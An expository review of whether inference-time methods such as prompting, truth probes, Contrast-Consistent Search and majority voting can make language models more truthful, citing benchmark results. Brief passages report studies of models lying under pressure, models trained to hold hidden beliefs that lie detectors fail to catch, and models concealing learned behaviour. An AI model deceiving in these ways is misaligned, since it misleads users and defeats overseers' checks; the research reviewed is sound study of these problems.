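# Can inference-time methods make a language model more truthful than its training made it?

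## What a method can change when the weights stay fixed

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how text continues. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the model's answers can still change. The same network may give one answer to a bare question, a different one when an instruction comes first, and a third when a program collects twenty answers and returns the most common. An inference-time method is any procedure that changes a model's answers without changing its weights ("inference" means running a trained model). Researchers have proposed many such methods to reduce false answers, but it is not obvious how they could work, because the network learns nothing new from them.

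### From a prompt to an answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set out what happens next. The network maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer an operation called attention updates every vector with information from other tokens, so that the vector for "it" comes to reflect the noun that "it" stands for. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. At the end the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one, given all the tokens so far:

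$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

After each run of the network, a decoding rule picks one token and appends it to the text. The network then runs on the longer text, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step and is the usual baseline in experiments. The main alternative is sampling, which draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens, and at temperature zero sampling becomes greedy decoding.

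Greedy decoding does not always return the model's most probable complete answer. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, that A has two equally likely continuations, and that B has one continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends on an answer with probability 0.30, although the answer starting with B has probability 0.36. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, note that finding the most probable complete response is intractable in the worst case, and they treat greedy decoding as a rough approximation. A model's ordinary answer therefore depends partly on the choice of decoding rule.

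The first and largest stage of training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on sample exchanges and on responses that people have ranked to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind a chatbot. Reasoning models are trained further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer. In some hybrid models, the user can switch this reasoning on or off. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this switch to compare the same weights in both modes.

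### Truthful, informative, honest

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call an answer truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement. A model that answered every question with "I have no comment" would therefore be perfectly truthful but useless, so they also call an answer informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) define a truthful system as one that asserts only what is true, and an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes. An honest system with a false belief will state a falsehood. They prefer truthfulness as a standard because an evaluator can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also warn that a system under pressure to make a false claim could pass a test of honesty by coming to believe the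 claim.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, took a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently under neutral questioning, then tested its honesty by pressing it to contradict that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A method could therefore make a model more truthful either by bringing its statements into line with its beliefs or by making the beliefs more accurate.

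People disagree about whether a model can *know* anything. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five philosophical definitions that would lead to different answers. The question about inference-time methods requires only a weaker notion, called latent knowledge. This is information in a model's weights that separates right answers from wrong ones but does not show in its ordinary answers.

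### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

Researchers have often tested their inference-time methods on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built by Lin and colleagues. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, all written to invite a common misconception. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, the largest version of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model) answered that you may develop arthritis. The reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the same model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest version answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative.

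In the main task, the model writes a full-sentence answer by greedy decoding, and human judges score it on the percentage of its answers that are true and the percentage that are informative. In the multiple-choice version, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each reference answer instead of having the model write one. The score is the share of the total probability that falls on the true answers. Outside checkers disagreed with 6 to 7% of the answer key.

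Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might answer falsely. The first is that it has not learned a task well enough. GPT-3, for example, answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. More training should help with such errors. The second is that a false answer is probable in the training text because people keep writing it, as with the claim that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Such an answer is called an imitative falsehood, and a model that learns the text better is more likely to give it. Among the models tested in 2021, the largest were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a version one-sixtieth its size.

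Awkward phrasing might have produced the same pattern, so Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on these controls, which is fair evidence that the misconceptions, rather than the syntax, caused the pattern. Ren and colleagues note that still larger models have since reversed the trend with size.

### Three kinds of false answer

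An inference-time method's chance of correcting a wrong answer depends on why the answer is wrong. Recent work supports distinguishing three cases.

A model may get a fact wrong because it never learned it, or because the fact is in the weights but the question fails to bring it out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but cannot say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They separate the two cases by the model's behaviour. A fact counts as stored if the model can supply it when given the source text that leads up to it, and as known only if the model also answers questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. By this measure, the strongest models they tested fail far more often at recall than at storage.

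In the remaining case, the model can readily produce the right answer but gives another. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three small models each question six times with a neutral prompt, and kept the questions that a model got right every time. When they changed the prompt, between 4% and 24% of the answers became false, depending on the model, the dataset and the change. The highest rates came from prompts that already contained wrong answers, but a mild change could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the neutral prompt, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt included a request to be factual and precise.

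Simhi and colleagues then tried to repair this with a sentence telling the model to be factual regardless of any issues in the text. It restored the right answer in 9 to 51% of the cases where the model had shown it could answer correctly. It helped in about 1 to 3% of the cases where the model had failed all six initial attempts.

In most cases of imitative falsehood, the model has probably learned the right answer but assigns a higher probability to a false one. The training data of a model trained on much of the web includes both the statement that knuckle-cracking is harmless and the warning that it causes arthritis. For any given question, though, this is a guess, and Lin and colleagues thought it hard to decide whether a model "knows" an answer that it does not give.

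### What a frozen model cannot gain

There is a general argument that no inference-time method can help with a fact the model never learned. It is based on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. By this theorem, processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, apply it to language models. Let $c$ be a question, $A$ its correct answer, $M$ the trained model, $T$ the transcript of everything a method gets out of the model, and $R$ the answer that the method returns. The method may query the model as often as it likes and choose each query in the light of earlier replies, but it consults nothing else. Then the facts can influence the final answer by one route only: they shaped the training data, which shaped the model,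 which produced the transcript, from which the method computed its answer. Information can leak away at each step, and random sampling adds noise but no news about the world. So

$$I(A;R \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;T \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;M \mid c)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how far knowing one thing narrows down the other.

By the inequality, if a question has $m$ equally likely answers and the model has $I$ bits of information about the right one, any method errs at least $1 - (I+1)/\log_2 m$ of the time, counting a refusal as an error. For example, a stranger's birthday has 365 possible dates. If the training data never mentioned it, the minimum error rate is 88%, no matter how long the model reasons or how many answers it votes over. Blind guessing does worse than this minimum, failing 364 times in 365. Three bits of relevant information would lower the minimum to 53%.

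The argument therefore rules out a gain only on facts that are absent from the weights, the prompt and the method itself. A prompt can contain a document, and a method can contain information if its designer fitted it to statements that people had marked true or false. In either case, the answer can draw on facts from outside the weights, and the inequality no longer applies in this form.

A method may still make better use of what the weights hold. Mutual information does not account for how hard information is to extract. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) illustrates this with encryption: an encrypted text carries as much information as the original, but a reader who cannot decrypt it can use none of it. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define information relative to an observer with limited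 computing power, and show that computation can create information in this sense. Huang and colleagues likewise conclude that a model improving on its own outputs without outside feedback acquires no new knowledge and at best extracts knowledge that was hard to reach.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish questions for which the model lacks computation from those for which it lacks information. They gave GPT-5 mini hard research questions and let it reason for increasing lengths. With a search tool, which let the model use the extra reasoning to find evidence, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without the tool, accuracy did not change even with nearly twenty times as much reasoning, and false answers rose by more than ten points.

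The theorem has a further limitation that matters for imitative falsehoods. If a model answered every yes-or-no question wrongly, its weights would hold complete information about the answers, and reversing each reply would make it perfect. But its replies need not reveal that they are wrong, so whoever reverses them must have learned this elsewhere. The problem is milder for a model that has learned both a popular error and its correction. The information may be there, but the method still needs a way to tell which answer is true.

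### Where a gain can come from

When a method raises a truthfulness score, the gain can have four sources.

*Surfacing* is a gain that comes from using the model's latent knowledge. The method finds a right answer that the model's ordinary output missed, because something in the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

*Reweighting* shifts probability among answers by a rule that does not depend on which answer is true, such as how often each one appears. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60% of samples and another in 40%, and each question has only one wrong answer that the model ever gives. Returning the majority answer over many samples pushes accuracy towards 100% on the first question and towards zero on the second. If more questions are like the first, the average score rises, but the method also makes wrong answers more frequent on the rest.

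*Added caution* raises truthfulness because the model answers less often or less specifically. In Lin and colleagues' original experiments, a prompt written to encourage truthful answers raised GPT-3's share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. More than nine tenths of the gain in true answers therefore came from answers that were uninformative.

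*Imported labels* are human judgments of true and false used to fit the method. They add information from outside the model and account for part of the gain.

A single method can draw on several of these at once. Surfacing and reweighting overlap somewhat, because frequent answers are generally more likely to be right than rare ones. Surfacing differs from reweighting on questions where the most frequent answer is wrong.

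### Four tests

One test of a method is whether it corrects errors that the model repeats confidently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that had the same meaning in the greedy output and in all fifteen further samples. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many of these consistent ones. A detector that flags disagreement among samples separated ordinary errors from right answers well, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it scored only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated errors. Voting can't correct the repeated errors either, because every vote goes to the same wrong answer. A method that does correct them must be using something other than how often an answer appears, though it could be using imported labels.

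A second test is whether the method raises pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, when $k$ is large. If each sample is independently correct with probability $q$, pass@k equals $1-(1-q)^k$. Raising $q$ from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles accuracy on the first try but leaves pass@100 at practically 1. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.05 lifts pass@100 from under 10% to over 99%. Gekhman and colleagues use pass@k, with up to 100 samples, to test whether reasoning makes effectively unreachable answers reachable or only makes likely answers more likely.

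Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, express the chance of a correct final answer as the chance that at least one candidate is correct, multiplied by the chance of choosing a correct candidate when there is one. On identical sets of candidate programs, choosing by the worked examples supplied with each task gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, against 376 when the model judged the candidates itself. Most of that gap arose because the judging step often returned no usable choice. Pass@k doesn't measure gains in choosing, so a method that surfaces knowledge by picking well among candidates would wrongly fail this test. A method can also wrongly pass on questions with few possible answers, because a hundred varied guesses will include the right one by luck.

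A method that makes a model more cautious should be compared with the original model at the same rate of answering. The rate of false answers is the share of questions answered times the error rate among those answers, so lowering either one can reduce it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, but with the method it answers only 60 and gets 24 wrong. It gives 16 fewer false answers, but its error rate is still 40%. The fair comparison is with the original model when it is allowed to decline the 40 questions on which it is least confident. Such shifts toward declining are common. When more reasoning reduced Grok-3 mini's false answers on a set of short factual questions, Zhao and colleagues found that 93.1% of the replies that were no longer false were refusals to answer.

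The last test is whether the gains from methods fitted to labelled examples carry over to questions unlike those used for fitting. Tan and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to spot the repeated errors described above. For the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, a probe trained and tested on trivia questions scored 0.82, while one trained on science questions and tested on the same trivia scored 0.69. The drop suggests that part of what the first probe learned was specific to its dataset. The second score is still well above chance and is better evidence that the activations contain some information about truth, although science and trivia questions are not very different.

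## How much models know but do not say

An inference-time method can draw out only what a model has already learned, so its possible gain depends on how much the model knows but does not say. Some researchers have tried to measure this by looking inside the network for a signal that separates true statements from false ones. Others have compared what a model answers under very favourable prompts with what it answers when simply asked.

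### Reading truth from activations

To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects statements that people have marked true or false, runs each one through the model, and saves an activation vector from one layer. The usual choice is the vector for the last token. Information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole statement. The probe then learns to predict the label from the vector, without ever seeing the words. The simplest kind is linear:

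$$p(x)=\sigma(\theta\cdot\phi(x)+b)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the activation vector for statement $x$, training fits $\theta$ and $b$ to the labels, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The vector $\theta$ defines a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it a statement lies. Training the probe does not change the model's weights.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, built similar probes for LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, but used small neural networks rather than linear probes. They followed a design by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, training the probes on statements about several topics, such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and testing them on a topic left out of training. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, which looks like good evidence of a general signal for truth.

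They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from about 82% to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. New probes trained on the affirmative versions of the same facts and on negated statements about companies reached only 53 to 60% on the negated facts. The original probes had probably learned some property that accompanies truth in plain affirmative sentences but not in other kinds of sentences.

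How well a probe detects errors also depends on which token it reads. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) compared probes at different tokens in models' free-form answers. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the signal of correctness is strongest at "Hartford". At telling Mistral-7B-Instruct's right trivia answers from its wrong ones, a probe at the last token scored 0.71 (where 0.5 is chance), and a probe at the answer itself scored 0.85. The best measure based on the model's token probabilities scored 0.75, and asking the model whether its answer was right scored 0.74. The activations therefore carry some information about correctness that these simpler methods miss.

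The signal did not generalize well between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance, but they rarely beat the token-probability score, which needs no training. The exceptions were pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that a model has several signals of correctness, each specific to a skill, rather than one universal signal.

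They also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. This made little difference on questions the model usually got right, but gains reached 30 to 40 points on some groups of harder questions. These included questions where the model gave the same wrong answer in at least half the samples and the right answer at least once. Choosing the most common answer tends to fail on such questions, so the probe must have used something other than frequency. However, it had learned from labelled answers to the same kind of question, so those labels contributed to the gain.

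### Contrast-Consistent Search

People can't label statements as true or false when only the model knows the answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to train a probe without labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It relies on the fact that either a statement or its negation must be true, but not both.

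The method turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts. For "Are cats mammals?", $x^+$ is the question followed by "Yes" and $x^-$ is the question followed by "No". The model processes both, and CCS saves the two activation vectors. It subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. It then trains a linear probe to minimise

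$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one. A probe could satisfy that term alone by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. Neither term uses the correct answer.

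The formula also gives scores of 0.1 and 0.9 a penalty of 0.01, so it can sort the questions into two groups but cannot identify which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues tried each group as "yes" and kept the better result. They also outlined a way to identify the "yes" group without labels, in principle, using statements joined by "and".

Across ten datasets and five models from before 2023, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one label, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels averaged 83.7%. Changing the wording of the prompt also affected the accuracy of CCS about half as much as that of the models' own answers. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

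At the time, this was encouraging evidence that a model could represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, though it was less direct than it looks. Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had much the same effect as wrongly answered ones, so the model may have been confused by the unusual format rather than misled by the wrong answers. Many of the datasets also ask about a text in the prompt, such as whether a film review is positive, so success on them reveals little about facts stored in the weights.

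### What else satisfies the formula

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS formula does not single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can give $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$. The two scores add up to one and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. Any way of dividing the questions in two therefore satisfies the formula as well as truth does.

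The theorem shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review and ran CCS on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the trained probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more natural version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt.

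They also compared CCS with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most and ignores logical consistency. The two methods agreed far more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Burns and colleagues had found that a version based on this technique reached 70.1% accuracy, close to the 71.2% of CCS. CCS seems to work mainly because the paired texts make the difference between a right and a wrong answer prominent, with the consistency formula adding little. When something else is more prominent, both methods tend to find that instead.

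Levinstein and Herrmann reached a similar conclusion using simple facts and their negations. Their CCS probes for LLaMA 30B had very low loss but were only 50 to 57% accurate. The minimum possible accuracy was 50%, because the scoring keeps the better of the two labellings. At two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not", despite the step meant to hide it.

Their broader argument also applies to probes trained on labels. A property such as "true and commonly believed" behaves as consistently under negation as truth does, so CCS cannot distinguish the two. A labelled training set cannot easily distinguish them either, because researchers have to choose statements that everyone agrees on, and for those statements truth and common belief nearly coincide. They differ on imitative falsehoods, where a probe that had learned to detect common belief would classify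 the misconception as true.

Later work has weakened the negative findings but not overturned them. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models have both general truth directions and directions specific to one domain, and reviews work that attributes the negation failures to a two-dimensional signal. If one direction marks truth in all statements and another reverses its meaning under negation, a probe trained only on affirmative statements may learn a mixture of the two. Probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets apparently transfer much better than probes trained on one.

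Even so, a probe that transfers across topics may fail when a model says one thing and believes another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to have hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. When a prompt told models to lie, four kinds of lie detector worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still performed well, partly because Cooney had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs. He concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

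### *Inside-Out*: measuring hidden knowledge

A probe that sorts statements into true and false may be detecting only the model's uncertainty. Recognising that an answer is a guess does not require knowing the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore defined knowledge by how well a score ranks different answers to the same question. For a question $q$ and a scoring method $S$,

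$$K_q(S)=\frac{\text{number of right–wrong pairs in which } S \text{ ranks the right answer higher}}{\text{number of right–wrong pairs}}$$

A value of 1, which the paper calls perfect knowledge, means every right answer outranks every wrong one. The full definition averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording per question.

They compared two kinds of score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. The ones they tried were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model called a proposed answer correct when shown it. For the internal score, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations as it read the question and answer. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external score does.

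In one of their examples, the question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The generation probability ranked three pairs correctly, the self-check five and the probe all eight. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at only 0.465, though, so as a yes-or-no test it would have rejected that right answer.

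Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers chose these kinds of question because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the answer from greedy decoding, and added the true answer from the dataset if the model had not produced it. Another language model graded the answers against the true one. The researchers checked its grades on 1,080 examples by hand and estimated its accuracy at above 99%.

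The probe ranked answers better than the best external score for every model and every relation. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the external score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The self-check was the best external score throughout, and it did especially well on Llama. Much of the knowledge that seems hidden when measured by the probability of generating an answer can therefore be recovered by showing the model the answer and asking about it.

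For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. In 9% of all questions, the model never generated the true answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate when the researchers added it to the candidates. The figure is 7.2% when counting only questions where no sample was right in any wording and the model gave the true answer a probability below 0.01. A method that only samples answers and chooses among them would almost never succeed on these questions, however well it chose.

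Gekhman and colleagues then tested whether the better ranking leads to better answers. For each question, they returned the sampled answer that each method scored highest.

| Way of choosing the answer | Average accuracy over three models |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added | 32.0% |
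| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe's gain over greedy decoding is 12% in relative terms but only 2.5 percentage points. Choosing the most probable sample gives 1.1 of those points without the probe, because greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. The other 1.4 points are therefore the better estimate of what the probe adds. Gemma had the largest gap in ranking, but its accuracy rose only from 22.7% to 23.7%. This is possible because a score can order most pairs correctly and still rank a wrong answer first.

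### What the model knows and what the probe learned

The probe in *Inside-Out* was trained on labels, but it is unlikely to have learned the tested facts from them. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions and removed those that overlapped with the test, so the labels did not include facts such as who was married to whom in the test questions. The probe may have learned general patterns from the labels, such as which kinds of company tend to be right answers, but the questions covered relations that are hard to guess, which limits how much such patterns could help. The rest of the information must have come from the model's activations, and therefore from its weights.

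The researchers also restricted the probe's training data to questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. If a probe is trained on all of a model's answers, it may learn to detect familiar questions, because most right answers come from familiar questions and most wrong ones from unfamiliar ones. That would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

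This choice also strengthens the 9% result. The probe ranked the never-generated answers first even though the right answers it was trained on were ones the model found likely, which could have taught it to favour likely answers and rank the never-generated ones lower.

The labels supply a way of reading the activations. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are good and all the information in them comes from the uncle, but he does not believe them and would not act on them. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe's output counts as the model's belief only if the model also uses the same information to produce its own output. The probe's accuracy alone cannot show this, so an experimenter would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see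 whether the model's answers change.

The comparison in *Inside-Out* is also uneven, because the internal score was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores were not trained at all. Strictly, a model has hidden knowledge only if an internal score beats every possible external one, and the experiment included only three. A better prompt for the self-check, or a trained combination of output probabilities, might close part of the gap.

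The experiment is good evidence that the models have latent knowledge, but weaker evidence that a method could use it without help. If a system chose its answers with such a probe, the facts would come from the model, but the ability to recognise them would come partly from human labels. Training can sometimes get a model to reveal more. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) gave a model extra weights that led it to report behaviour it had learned to conceal, but their technique is not an inference-time method because it adds trained weights.

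### *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*: measuring knowledge from outside

Researchers cannot read the activations of most commercial models, so Calderon and colleagues tested storage and recall through behaviour alone. They built a benchmark called WikiProfile, with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles, and collected eight responses to every question from each of 13 models.

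A fact has a subject and an object that comes later in the article. To test whether a model had encoded the fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to just before the object, typically about 100 words. In one task the model had to continue the text, and in the other it had to answer a question that replaced the last sentence. The model counted as having encoded the fact if more than half of its gradable responses were right in at least one task. Thinking, meaning writing out intermediate steps before the answer, was turned off so that the model could not work out a fact it had not stored.

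The researchers tested whether the model knows the fact by removing the article and asking four questions, two for the object and two for the subject, in different wordings. The model counts as knowing the fact only if more than half of its gradable responses to each of the four questions are right.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, leading models at the time of the study, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, such models failed to recall 25 to 33%. With thinking, models trained for reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, though the strongest models still could not recall about 11 to 12% of all facts. Thinking recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as a sign that thinking mainly helps a model recall what it has stored.

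Smaller models more often failed because they had not encoded the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded and could not work out fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. As encoding improved, failures of recall made up a growing share of the remaining errors. The share of all facts that a model had encoded but could not recall even with thinking peaked at 33%. A larger model may therefore have more latent knowledge for an inference-time method to surface, even though it is more accurate.

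The facts that models failed to recall were often rare. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the articles and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, a difference of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points. Recall also depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question asked for the object but 74% when it asked for the subject. Models did about as well in both directions on multiple-choice questions, so they could often recognise an answer they could not produce.

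These results support *Inside-Out* without using a probe. They also suggest a different interpretation of it. Calderon and colleagues propose that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's activations. On this view, the probe and the article passage are two ways of reaching the same stored facts.

The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it reliably answers all four questions. Someone who asks only one of those questions would see fewer failures. The encoding tasks also include a passage from the source, and although the researchers selected facts that are hard to guess from it, its clues could still contribute to a right answer. The facts all come from Wikipedia, which the developers of these models very likely included in training,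 so a rate of 95 to 98% on them is weak evidence about facts from a local newspaper or a specialist manual.

### The most a method could recover

For the small models in *Inside-Out*, any method that only chooses among the samples, whether by voting, self-check or a probe, can reach at most 44.3% accuracy. It will probably fall short of that, because some of the right samples must be lucky guesses. If nothing in the model distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one, a method can pick the lucky one only by chance. The table's 32.0% is more informative, because it shows how often a simple probe can identify the true answer when someone supplies it. It suggests that latent knowledge could raise accuracy by about 11 points above greedy decoding. Choosing among samples gained only 2.5 of those points. Gaining the rest would require a method that makes the model generate answers it now almost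 never gives.

A better probe might find more than these 11 points, because a linear probe sets only a lower bound on the information in the activations. WikiProfile's encoding test gives something closer to an upper bound.

By that test, the strongest models had 25 to 33 points to gain on Wikipedia facts, and thinking already supplied more than half of that. Other inference-time methods could add at most the remaining 11 or 12 points, or match some of thinking's gains with less computation. Even this may be optimistic, because the encoding test gives the model a passage leading up to the answer, while a method that starts from a bare question has to find an equally good cue. For a smaller model such as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, only methods that bring in outside information can help with the 23% of facts it had not encoded and could not work out.

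These limits apply to right answers, not to truthfulness, which added caution can raise without recovering any additional facts.

Neither benchmark was designed around popular misconceptions, where a model has probably learned both the true answer and the myth. The most a method could gain on such questions depends less on how many facts the model has stored than on whether its activations distinguish what is true from what is widely believed. Probes trained on uncontroversial statements cannot show whether they do.

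## Voting among sampled answers

The simplest way to choose among a model's sampled answers is to take the most common one. This requires no probe, labels or access to activations, so it works even with a commercial model that returns only text. Voting has produced large gains in mathematics, but the evidence that it makes models more truthful about facts is much more mixed.

### The procedure and its variants

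Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022. It has four steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before its final answer.
2. Sample $N$ responses to the same prompt, at a temperature above zero so that they differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

In symbols, if $y_i$ is the final answer of response $i$, the method returns

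$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i=y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i=y]$ is 1 if response $i$ gave the answer $y$ and 0 otherwise.

Early gains from voting were large. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single reasoned answer and 74.4% with a vote among 40 such answers, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

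Counting identical answers works when they are numbers or option letters, but two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. Several variants avoid the need for exact matches. Universal self-consistency shows all the responses to a language model and asks it to pick the most consistent one. Soft self-consistency ignores frequency and picks the response whose tokens have the highest average probability. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2026) append a few trained tokens to each response, use the activations there as a summary of its meaning, and return the response most similar to the others.

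These variants have had small effects on free-form answers to TruthfulQA questions. In Oh and Lee's tests, universal self-consistency raised the share of true answers from 48.0% to 50.6% for Llama-3.3-70B but lowered it from 43.6% to 43.1% for Qwen3-8B. They did not report how informative the answers were, so some of the gain could come from more cautious answers.

### Voting returns the mode

A model that reasons before answering can reach the same answer in many ways. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the sum over all the lines of reasoning $z$ that end in it:

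$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(z,y\mid x)$$

Each sample is one draw from this distribution. As the number of samples grows, the most frequent answer becomes the most probable answer in the distribution, called its mode.

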